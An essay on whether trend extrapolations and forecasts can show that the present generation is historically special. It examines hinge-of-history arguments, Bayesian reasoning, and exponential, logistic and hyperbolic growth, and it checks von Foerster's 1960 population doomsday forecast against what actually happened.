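# Can forecasts show that the present generation is special?

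## What does it mean to call the present generation special?

Many writers have claimed that people alive today live at an exceptional point in history, one that will determine what happens for a very long time. The best-known statements of this view in recent philosophy come from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. He wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during "the hinge of history". William MacAskill points out in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020) that Parfit gave no argument for this claim in print. Parfit did offer one in a 2015 talk. He argued that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end a species that lives on a single planet, so the danger will fall once people have spread to others.

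Other writers have looked for the turning point in data. They extend long series on population, economic output or computing forward and find a break within the lives of people now alive. Parfit's own claim, which covers a few centuries, would not be enough to show that the present generation is special. At 30 years to a generation, three centuries hold ten generations, and evidence that the decisive period falls somewhere among the ten does not show that it falls in this one.

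### Records, transitions and pivotal times

In his 2011 passage, Parfit made three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. He claimed that the world has never changed so fast, which is a claim about a record. He also claimed that people will soon have greater powers to transform their surroundings and themselves, which is about a transition. His third claim, that humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acts wisely, is about a pivotal time.

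We can measure whether a generation has set a record, though the answer is only as reliable as the older figures. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, written while he was co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history combined. That is striking, but anything that keeps rising sets a new record in every generation, so a record level doesn't distinguish one generation from the next.

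A record growth rate is stronger evidence, since a high rate cannot last. MacAskill calculates that if the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, its output for every atom in the galaxy would be 10^19 times today's entire world output. He regards the present speed of growth as the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. He says that anyone who thinks it even 10 percent likely that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should assign a probability of at least 10 percent to our being among the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over the roughly 330 generations in that period, 10 percent comes to about 0.03 percent for each. MacAskill makes the same objection in terms of centuries, arguing that fast growth makes the present unusual without making it more important than some century in the next few millennia.

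A claim about a transition is more specific. The claim is that something happens once, within present lifetimes. Supporting it requires data, a model of the process that produced the data, and some reason to think that the change will not repeat later. For example, the United Nations report *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance that world population peaks within this century at 80 percent. A United Nations statement of July 2024 projects that population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. A child born in 2024 would be about sixty at the peak, so there can be decent evidence that a historic turning point falls within present lifetimes. Fertility statistics cannot settle whether that peak will have lasting consequences.

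MacAskill himself later used an argument of this kind. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that he had become much more willing to believe that human-level AI would arrive within a few years, and that the next five or ten years "really are a special time". His reason was that AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. If he is right, progress in AI should be unusually fast during that growth. The conclusion that this is a decisive moment in history requires a further premise about what the resulting systems would do and how long the effects would last.

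A time is pivotal if events during it determine much of what happens afterwards, whether or not anyone living at the time can steer them. Evidence that a time is pivotal must show that the later world would have been different had those events gone differently, and that the difference would not have faded within a few generations. To call the present the *most* pivotal time, one must also compare it with future times, about which nobody has any data. A curve of economic output shows neither how history would otherwise have gone nor how pivotal future times will be.

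MacAskill wanted a concept that would help people who want to do good decide whether to spend their money now or invest it for later. At a real return of 5 percent, invested money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities. He therefore defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at that time. The hinge of history hypothesis then becomes the claim that we live at the most influential time ever. In his chapter, MacAskill judges this quite unlikely.

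A time can be pivotal without being influential. MacAskill's blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) acknowledges that "most influential" combines two ideas, how pivotal a moment is and how much people can do about it. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could shape the entire future of the human race but has no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer lives at a pivotal time but not an influential one, because nobody then could turn resources into large amounts of expected good. Ignorance could leave the present generation in the same position. The hunter-gatherer's time also need not be the peak of any curve, since a time can be pivotal with no record or visible transition to mark it.

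In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) asks whose probabilities should be used to calculate the "expected good" in this definition. MacAskill uses our own. But by our probabilities the hunter-gatherer could have done an enormous amount of good, which seems to make that time influential after all. Mogensen suggests imagining that the people of the time had tried to do the most good, choosing their actions by their own beliefs, and then valuing the results by ours. On that reading the example works. He is less satisfied with the distinction between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent winning more people over to impartial altruism as investment but seems to count lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending, and Mogensen finds no principle that separates the two.

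Mogensen also objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is different from Parfit's. MacAskill's includes the claim that an astronomical number of people will live after us, while Parfit's hinge was a time of danger, when it is uncertain whether anyone will. If we knew that MacAskill's version were true, we would know that humanity survives, so preventing extinction in this century would not be urgent, whereas under Parfit's version nothing would be more urgent. Evidence of high extinction risk therefore supports Parfit's claim and, taken by itself, counts against MacAskill's.

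### The "most important century"

Karnofsky's version of the idea combines a transition with a pivotal time. In the roadmap to the *"Most important century"* series on his blog, Cold Takes, he defines the phrase as two claims. First, people will develop technologies this century after which "humans as we know them" will no longer be the main force in world events, and this is the last chance to shape how that change happens. Second, whatever becomes the main force, whether digital people, misaligned AI or something else, will create highly stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years.

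According to a follow-up post, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, the first part would make this the most important century for humanity. If enough of the long-run future also becomes fixed, this could be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, which Karnofsky considers less likely. He adds that the first bacteria could have called theirs the most important five-billion-year period, the first complex animals could have called theirs the most important eon, and a digital person in 2080 could call theirs the most important decade. He says they could all be right.

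Perhaps they could, but then the superlative depends heavily on the unit of time and on whose history is at issue. Neither part of the definition gives a way to rank this century against, say, the one in which people first planted crops. Karnofsky does not rely much on the ranking. He chose the phrase largely as a wake-up call, and he would still think his picture right in important respects if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now. Without the superlative, his definition still makes the substantial claims that a transition will occur by 2100 and that what people do before it will have lasting effects.

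### Priors, evidence and forecasts

Arguments about such claims use the idea of prior probability, which is the probability of a claim before considering the evidence in question. Mogensen gives the example of a party with 20 guests, four of whom the host secretly admires. A guest who knows only this should assign a 20 percent chance to being among the four and a 5 percent chance to being the one the host admires most.

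A prior of this kind requires a reference class, the set of cases to group the new one with. Karnofsky's example is a founder who says that a start-up will be the next Google. The share of all start-ups that end up anything like Google (the base rate) is tiny, but it is presumably much higher among those that already have ten million paying customers. The founder's company belongs to both classes, and we can't choose between them by arithmetic alone.

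Evidence then moves the prior. The Bayes factor measures by how much: it is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that the host of the party writes to one of the guests the next day to say thank you. Suppose also that she would do so with a probability of 90 percent for the guest she admires most and 30 percent for any other guest. The Bayes factor is 90/30, or 3. The calculation is easiest in odds:

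posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The guest began with odds of 1 to 19. After the letter, the odds are 3 to 19, a probability of 3/22, or about 14 percent. The letter has nearly tripled the probability, but the guest is still probably not the favourite.

For comparison, MacAskill reports that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05) has, under certain assumptions, a Bayes factor of around 3, and that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as "decisive". A factor of 100 would take the party guest to 84 percent. The same factor would take a claim with a prior of one in a million only to about one in 10,000. (A footnote in MacAskill's chapter gives the formula for the posterior odds under the name of the Bayes factor, but his calculations use the term in the ordinary way.)

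A record level is little evidence of whether a time is pivotal. In a series that always rises, every generation sees a record, whether or not its time is pivotal. The record is equally probable either way, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

A selection effect occurs when the way people gather cases creates the pattern they find. If a bus company asks its passengers how full their bus was, most answers will come from people on crowded buses, because that is where most passengers are, and the company will overestimate how full its average bus is. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) revisits an argument about a similar effect in history, that society remembers fewer events the further back one looks, so important events may seem to cluster near the present even if nothing has accelerated. The paper accepts this argument only in part, because a few of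 the greatest milestones would probably keep their importance over time.

One way to test a forecasting method is to make a backdated forecast, which applies the same method to only the data available at an earlier date. Suppose a homeowner estimates from the builders' progress that a new kitchen will be ready in two months. If the same method gives "two months" when applied to the progress made by March, May and July, the latest estimate deserves little trust. Old published forecasts are a looser test, since the method may have changed along with the data. For instance, the United Nations' estimate of the chance that population growth ends this century rose from around 30 percent to 80 percent in the ten years before 2024.

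The United Nations attributes that rise to fertility falling faster than its demographers had expected in some of the most populous countries. The forecast is a conclusion drawn from the fall in fertility, so counting both as reasons to expect a peak would count the same evidence twice. This holds for forecasts generally. Given the data and the assumptions, the forecast follows with certainty whether the claim at issue is true or false, so its Bayes factor is 1. A forecast can still inform someone who has not seen the data, and a method's record of past success is additional evidence. But two people who fit different curves to the same population figures may get dates centuries apart, or one of them may get no date at all, and the difference comes entirely from the curves.

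## Which kinds of trend pick out a date, and which do not?

Most of the series that people use to argue that the present is special show one of four patterns: no trend, exponential growth, logistic growth (which begins like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling) and hyperbolic growth.

### Records

Suppose a village has measured its rainfall for 100 years and the climate has not changed. Each year is equally likely to be the wettest, so the chance that the latest year holds the record is 1 in 100. After n years it is 1/n. This holds for any continuous distribution of rainfall, provided that the years are independent. Joachim Krug's *Records in a changing world* adds up these chances over all the years to get the expected number of records so far, which for large n is about ln n + 0.577 (ln is the natural logarithm). For 100 years that comes to 5.2, and nearly three of those are expected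 in the first ten years, when there are few earlier years to beat.

So without a trend, a record in year 100 would be a surprise. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, work out what happens when the series rises by a fixed amount at each step, with random scatter around the rise. If the scatter follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes such as each year's highest flood, the chance that the nth value is a record is

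(1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−cn))

where c is the rise per step divided by the scale of the scatter. In a long series the bottom line approaches 1, and the chance settles at 1 − e^(−c). For c = 1 that is 63 percent, and for c = 3 it is 95 percent. It never falls below that level, however long the series gets.

A record in year 100 is therefore about 95 times as probable if the village's rainfall has a trend of c = 3 as it is with no trend. That is a large Bayes factor, so the villagers should conclude that their rainfall is rising. But the record doesn't single out year 100, because with that trend years 99 and 101 each have the same 95 percent chance of setting one. Over recent generations, world population and world output have risen by much more per generation than they fluctuate, so a new record in either shows only that the series has a trend.

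### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is always proportional to its size:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N₀ × e^(rt)

A quantity that grows exponentially at a rate r has a doubling time of (ln 2)/r, or roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. At 3 percent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten points out that exponential growth is so common in nature and society that it does not make a quantity special.

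It does not make any moment special either. From the formula,

N(t + s) = e^(rs) × N(t)

so moving along the curve by s years has exactly the same effect as multiplying the whole curve by a constant. If two people at different dates each draw a chart of the past with the latest value at the top, the two charts are identical. With a doubling time of 15 years, the level 30 years back is a quarter of the latest one, the level 60 years back is about 6 percent, and everything more than 100 years back lies below 1 percent and looks flat. There seems to be a "knee" where growth took off, and it always seems to be recent. A blog post titled *singularity is near* (2005) quotes the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson on this: wait five years, plot the data again, and the knee will have moved forward five years. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, the curve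 is a straight line and the knee disappears.

The writer Kevin Kelly used the same property against predictions of a technological "singularity" in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his site The Technium. He argued that an exponential chart looks nearly vertical at whatever date it ends, so people could have announced an imminent singularity at any time. Kelly is wrong to call the slope at the end infinite, since an exponential has a finite slope everywhere and how steep it looks depends on the scale of the axes. But he is right that the apparent turning point in exponential growth moves with the observer.

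The best-known example of the illusion comes from Derek de Solla Price, a historian who pioneered the statistical study of science. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he estimated that between 80 and 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. That share follows from a constant rate of growth and the length of a career, not from anything particular to the 1960s.

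Price had found that the number of scientific journals grew by about 5 percent a year, and Price, in *The Chicago lectures*, gives this as a doubling every 15 years. Suppose that the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles at the same pace, and that each of them works for 45 years. Forty-five years is three doublings, so 45 years ago the number who had ever become scientists was 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of today's figure. Those people have all retired. Everyone who joined since then is still at work, which makes

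1 − 1/8 = 87.5 percent

of all the scientists there have ever been. For a career of length L and a doubling time D, the share is 1 − 2^(−L/D). A doubling time of 10 years gives 96 percent, and one of 20 years gives 79 percent.

This formula does not include the date. A scientist in 1800 or 1900 could have made the same claim, provided that growth had been steady. According to Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price found that growth had been steady since the early eighteenth century. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books rightly concluded that the statement "has been true from the beginning".

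The estimate that 90 percent of all scientists who ever lived are alive today describes growth up to now, and it would be the same if growth stopped tomorrow. Gastfriend, in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, says that if science is growing exponentially, the upheavals of the past 200 years are only a small part of what is to come. That could be true, but it depends on growth continuing, which the 90 percent figure can't show.

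The same arithmetic applies to records of talent. Krug shows that if the number of competitors grows by a factor a each round, and ability has the same distribution every time, the chance that a given round produces a new record approaches (a − 1)/a. For 45-year cohorts of scientists, a is 8 and the chance is again 7/8. So on these assumptions the most gifted scientist in history so far is probably at work today, but this was just as probable for every earlier cohort. The chance is much lower when the pool grows slowly. For the Olympic Games, Krug reports an estimated growth factor of 1.08 over four years, which gives each Games only about a 7 percent chance of a new record. Athletes actually break records far more often than that, so they must have been improving.

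### Logistic growth

Exponential growth in a finite world has to end somewhere. The standard way to include the ending is the logistic equation:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y nears L, the bracket approaches zero. The curve is steepest at y = L/2 and flattens after that.

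This midpoint is a real turning point. It comes once, and everyone who knows the curve will agree on its date, whenever they live. If an important series passed its midpoint during the present generation, this generation would have a good claim to be special with respect to that series.

The midpoint is hard to locate in advance. The ceiling affects early data only through the bracket, which is almost exactly 1 early on, whatever the ceiling is. If two series have the same early growth but one has a ceiling ten times as high, they still differ by less than 2 percent when the lower series has reached 2 percent of its ceiling. Few historical estimates are anywhere near that accurate. Yet the higher series reaches its midpoint 3.3 doubling times later. For a quantity that doubles every 30 years, that is a century, or more than three generations.

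Better statistics may not help much. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fits logistic curves to artificial data and finds that measurements from only the early and middle part of the curve are compatible with an extremely wide range of ceilings. Those measurements still contain some information about the ceiling, because the study assumes that the true curve is logistic.

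A logistic fit picks out a date by assuming that growth has been slowing very slightly from the start. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that without this assumption the data may contain no information about the date. The paper constructs a family of sigmoids (S-shaped curves) that grow exactly exponentially up to half their ceiling and slow down only after that. The curves are all identical until the one with the lowest ceiling reaches its halfway mark, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements before then would not reveal which curve we are on. Real processes can easily violate the logistic assumption. For example, if the first people to adopt a technology differ from everyone else, their behaviour may reveal nothing about when the majority will follow or how many will.

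Sandberg and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They sampled five noisy points from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the growth rate was known in advance. These averages are a poor guide to how much the five points contributed, because the procedure began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is already 1. The researchers also warn that a single run is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

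According to Sandberg and colleagues, logistic curves fitted too early typically put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. These are the same mistake, because a logistic curve's midpoint lies at half its ceiling. When the researchers fitted such curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint moved later as the forecast date did, until the epidemic reached its true midpoint.

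Forecasts of "peak oil" have a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Later forecasters, not all of whom used fitted curves, kept predicting that the world peak would come soon, while world production continued to rise. A logistic model of COVID-19 published in July 2020 forecast a total of about 14 million infections worldwide, but by September 2021 there had already been at least ten times that many cases.

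Fitting an S-curve gives little evidence that the present generation is special, because forecasters in any generation before the true midpoint would tend to place the midpoint in their own time. A fitted midpoint near the present is therefore not much more probable if the true one is near than if it is far off, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow sharply.

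Better forecasts require knowing what slows a trend. For example, the United Nations projection that population will peak in the 2080s uses fertility rates, which measure part of the slowdown directly.

### Hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth the percentage growth rate stays constant. Now suppose instead that it rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so that a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. One possible reason is that more people produce more knowledge and more knowledge allows the population to grow faster. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, sets up a pair of equations of this kind and derives from them, once the population is large enough,

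dN/dt = N²/C

with C a constant. To solve it, divide both sides by N². The left-hand side is then the rate at which 1/N falls, so 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. A number that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date. Call the date T:

1/N = (T − t)/C, and so N = C/(T − t)

A hyperbola has a singularity date, T, at which N is infinite and 1/N is zero. The 1960 forecast that world population would go to infinity in 2026 came from a curve of essentially this form. Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N against time, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that reaches zero at T. On the same plot, an exponential approaches zero without reaching it, and a logistic curve levels off above zero.

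For N to double, the time left has to halve. The doubling time is therefore half of the time left, whatever the value of C. With C set at 480 billion person-years, an invented figure that makes the numbers round, the curve runs as follows:

| Years left until T | Population (billions) | Growth per year | Years until it doubles | Person-years lived until it doubles (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
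| 480 | 1 | 0.21% | 240 | 333 |
| 240 | 2 | 0.42% | 120 | 333 |
| 120 | 4 | 0.83% | 60 | 333 |
| 60 | 8 | 1.67% | 30 | 333 |
| 30 | 16 | 3.33% | 15 | 333 |

A generation that begins 480 years before T sees the population rise by about 7 percent in 30 years, while one that begins 60 years before T sees it double. The formula gives an infinite population at the end of the next generation, so the population must stop following the formula before then.

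All observers on a hyperbola also agree about the date. The growth rate is r = 1/(T − t), so anyone can find T by adding 1/r to the current year. The growth rate is 0.21 percent with 480 years left and 1.67 percent with 60 years left. In these cases 1/r is about 480 and 60, so both observers arrive at the same T. The same calculation on an exponential growing at a constant 3 percent gives 1833 in the year 1800, 1933 in 1900 and 2033 in 2000. Kelly's description of the singularity as "a traveling mirage that moves along with us" is accurate for exponentials but not for hyperbolas. Backdated forecasts can therefore test a hyperbola fitted to real data, since T should be the same whichever year the forecast is made from.

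The date depends on the assumption that the growth rate rises in exact proportion to N. If it rises in proportion to N raised to some power p instead, the time left is 1/(p × r), where r is the current growth rate. At a current growth rate of 2 percent, the singularity is 50 years away if p = 1, 100 years away if p = 0.5 and 500 years away if p = 0.1. If p = 0, growth is exponential and there is no singularity date. So we can't tell from the present growth rate alone whether there is a singularity date, and we need a long stretch of past data to estimate p.

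Felten doubts that literal singularities have any basis in theory and says that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. In a comment on his post, Paul Christiano disagreed, pointing out that population growth had at different times been 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent a year, and that growth in most measures of human output had sped up too. He accepted that growth rates cannot keep increasing forever. Both could be right, since a process may follow a hyperbola for centuries without getting anywhere near infinity.

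A trend that would reach infinity at a date T must fail by T, but it could fail much earlier. Yakovenko argues that population growth should stop following the hyperbola once the time left before T is comparable to a human lifespan. He bases this on an analogy with physical processes that follow one law over a wide range of scales but depart from it at the smallest scales, which is a rather weak basis for a date.

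The last column of the table follows from integration. To count the person-years lived between two dates, we add up the population over all the years between them. If τ₁ years are left at the first date and τ₂ at the second, the total is

∫ C/(T − t) dt = C × ln(τ₁/τ₂)

If population follows a hyperbola, periods in which the time left before the curve reaches infinity shrinks by the same ratio contain the same number of person-years. The 2,700 years in which the time left falls from 3,000 years to 300 contain as many person-years as the next 270 years, and as many as the 27 years after that. A person-year picked at random from that whole period therefore has a one in three chance of falling in the last 27 years, although they are less than 1 percent of the time. So if the hyperbola holds nearly to the end, it is not much of a coincidence for a person to live near the end, though it would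 be a coincidence for a randomly chosen century to fall there. Person-years are also concentrated near the end if exponential growth stops abruptly, since half of them then fall within the last doubling time. But people living during exponential growth cannot tell from the curve when it will stop.

### Adding a threshold to an exponential

An exponential yields a date only when someone adds a threshold, a level at which something is supposed to happen. If the quantity is now N, the threshold is K and the doubling time is D, the series reaches the threshold after

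D × log₂(K/N)

years. The curve supplies D and N. It does not supply K, which therefore needs its own defence.

Price added a threshold to his exponential when he warned that "scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant". He reasoned that continued growth would soon require more scientists than people. The review in The New York Review of Books puts scientific workers at about 2 percent of the labour force. Going from 2 to 100 percent takes 5.6 doublings, or 85 years at 15 years per doubling, if the labour force stays the same size. The threshold is indisputable, but it gives only a date by which growth must have slowed. Growth could slow at any time before then, with or without a crisis.

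A more ambitious kind of threshold is the level at which a quantity begins to have some great effect. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil relied on one in his reply to Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006). He concedes that "an exponential looks the same everywhere" and that infinity has nothing to do with his argument, but says the important point is when the curve reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million to 80 million, and the consequences were far greater, although the curve looked the same.

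Kurzweil is right that equal steps on a logarithmic chart can have very unequal effects. His example also shows that a forecast can be useful even with a vague threshold, as long as growth is fast. Suppose someone knew only that the network would become important somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million nodes. That range spans a factor of 1,000, but a network that doubles every year crosses it in only ten years. With Price's doubling time of 15 years, crossing it would take 150 years, or five generations.

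The same applies to Kurzweil's threshold for computers, the processing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he estimates at 10^14 to 10^16 calculations per second. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the figure Felten gives for Moore's law, this hundredfold range corresponds to only ten years. The exact threshold therefore matters less than the claim that something happens when computers reach it. Kurzweil says these figures cover only the hardware, and he argues separately that scientists will work out the software by studying the brain. If that argument fails, computers could pass 10^16 calculations per second on schedule without matching a human mind. Forecasts that extend other AI trends to a chosen level need a similar argument about what happens when AI reaches it.

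## What became of the forecast that world population would go to infinity in November 2026?

On 4 November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures and found that the curve went to infinity in late 2026. The day has now passed, so this is one of the few long-run forecasts we can check from beginning to end.

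### How the paper arrived at its date

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food and space, so each addition to their number lowers the growth rate, and the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his students thought that people might be an exception, because people can communicate and form coalitions. In the extreme case, all of humanity would act as one player in a game against nature, and the more people there were, the better that player would do. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

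growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

With k = 1 the growth rate is proportional to N, which gives the simple hyperbola. For any positive k the solution is

N = K/(T − t)^k

and the population still becomes infinite at the singularity date T.

The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, mostly from encyclopaedias, almanacs and demographic handbooks, and discarded any that seemed to copy another. They then used least squares to find the values of T, K and k that minimise the sum of the squared errors. This gave T = 2026.87 ± 5.50, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The typical error (the root mean square deviation) was about 7 percent.

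The fraction 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the margin of five and a half years either way was too wide to single out a month. According to a *Science* news story reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), The New York Times reported that von Foerster had looked for a suitable date near the middle of the range and found a Friday the 13th, which was also his birthday.

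The margin of 5.5 years covers only the uncertainty about the constants, assuming that population keeps following the curve. The paper plays down the risk that it won't by pointing out that 2026 was only 4 percent beyond the last observation. That is about right in years, but the extrapolation is much larger when measured in doublings of population. The fitted curve rises about 28-fold between the time of Christ and 1958 and another 28-fold by 2024, so the forecast to 2024 requires as many doublings as the whole period covered by the data.

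The fit also does not test the proposed mechanism, cooperation. The 24 totals show that growth sped up as the population rose, but they would look the same if something else had caused the speedup.

Von Foerster and his students expected technology to go on feeding everyone, as it had for a hundred generations, so they concluded that our descendants would not starve but "will be squeezed to death". They proposed that society build a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population at a chosen level. Since nobody wants to shorten lives, the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They listed heavy taxes on larger families among the measures that others had suggested.

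Von Foerster may not have meant the forecast literally. TIME (1960) reported that he did not really believe population would become infinite and was using the equation to get attention. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that the forecast originally had humanity "choke" to death. He also notes that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never admitted to a joke in his replies to critics.

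The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Growth slowed, so strictly speaking this did not refute the forecast. But the paper also claimed that in 1960 "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". That is a claim about how far we can trust the trend, and the population record since then is evidence for or against it.

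### The formula against the record

The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual population. The actual figures up to 2000 are United Nations estimates, and the one for 2023 is the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses. Each growth rate is the yearly average since the date in the row above.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
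| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | | |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 | 8.7% | 1.2% |

For three decades the formula's predictions were too low. World population had reached four billion by 1975, as Perry (2026) notes in *Should we fear falling birth rates more than overpopulation?*, but the formula does not reach that figure until 1980. People tracking the forecast noticed, as the follow-ups listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* show. James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in July 1975, and Stuart Umpleby's own follow-up, in September 1987, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The world passed five billion that year, more than two years earlier than the formula predicted.

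Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who looked back at the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. He found that hyperbolic growth consistently beat professional demographers' projections from the 1960s and 1970s, which kept underestimating how fast population would rise.

The forecast held up for longer than its early critics expected. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but that took about thirty years. One objection was that a population cannot double in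 less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in mid-2025, so the objection was no reason to distrust the formula's figures for 1980 or 2000.

The growth columns show the failure much earlier than the population columns. Between 1975 and 1990, the formula required growth to speed up to an average of 2.3 percent a year, but actual growth slowed to 1.8 percent. Population remained above the curve only because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. When Umpleby found it above the curve in 1987, it had for about a decade been growing too slowly to stay there. The growth rate is therefore the better test of a hyperbola, because the singularity date depends on growth accelerating.

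According to SciTechDaily, population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. The gap then widened quickly. The formula gives more than 25 billion people for 2020. On 13 November 2026, the Polish news site Interia put the actual number at about 8.3 billion (*Data końca świata 2026*, 2026).

The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut the authors had asked for, though no peoplo-stat brought this about. *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), from the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, lists the usual explanations: family planning, contraception, more education for women, the cost of raising children in cities, and lower child mortality, which meant that parents no longer needed extra births to be sure of surviving children.

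China tried something close to a control mechanism. According to Pielke's *What Demographic Prediction Can and Cannot Achieve*, the Chinese missile scientist Song Jian met Dutch mathematicians in the late 1970s who had adapted missile guidance equations to population. Song applied their method to Chinese data, projected more than four billion Chinese by 2080, and calculated the fertility path that would bring the population to an "optimal" 700 million instead. Pielke says these projections drove the one-child policy of 1980. When he and his colleagues reran the model 256 times with different inputs, nearly every run ended at 700 million, because the model's constraints allowed almost no other result.

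### Could Charlemagne have found the date?

As evidence that its date was stable, the 1960 paper described how closely past rulers could have predicted it. It said that "if Charlemagne had had Eq. 6" and the population figures available to him, "he could have predicted doomsday accurately within 300 years". Elizabeth I could have predicted it within 110 years and Napoleon within 30.

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, by Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), misreports this passage. In the original, the forecast date stays around 2026 and the 300 years are Charlemagne's margin of error, so his answer would have fallen between about 1727 and 2327. The 2025 paper instead has Charlemagne projecting a singularity 300 years into his future and Napoleon one 30 years ahead. That would put their doomsdays at roughly 1100 and 1840, and the date would move later for later observers, as it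 does with an exponential.

But Eq. 6 is the hyperbola itself, so the passage shows how well earlier rulers could have dated the singularity if they had already known that population follows a hyperbola. Whether it does is the question at issue. The margins fit this reading. On a hyperbola the time left is close to K/N, so anyone who knows K and misjudges the population by a quarter will misjudge the time left by about a quarter. In 800 there were 1,227 years left, and the margin of 300 years is 24 percent of that. The margin is 26 percent of the time left for Elizabeth in 1600 and 14 percent for Napoleon in 1810. The paper does not print the calculation, but we would expect errors of this size if the rulers had lacked only an accurate headcount.

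A proper backdated forecast would have to get the curve from the data as well. Yakovenko's fits come closer to this, using a function that begins as an exponential and gradually becomes a hyperbola. He finds that no single version of it covers all of history. The fit to data from 10,000 BCE to 1700 puts the singularity in 3130, while the fit to data from 1700 to 2000 puts it in 2030. A forecaster using this method in 1700 would have missed the 2026 date by more than a thousand years. The earlier curve, extended to the present, gives a population of about 0.8 billion, a tenth of the real one.

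| Data | Fitted by | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1700 | Yakovenko | 3130 |
| Time of Christ to 1958 | von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 2027 |
| 1700 to 2000 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| 1000 to 2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 |

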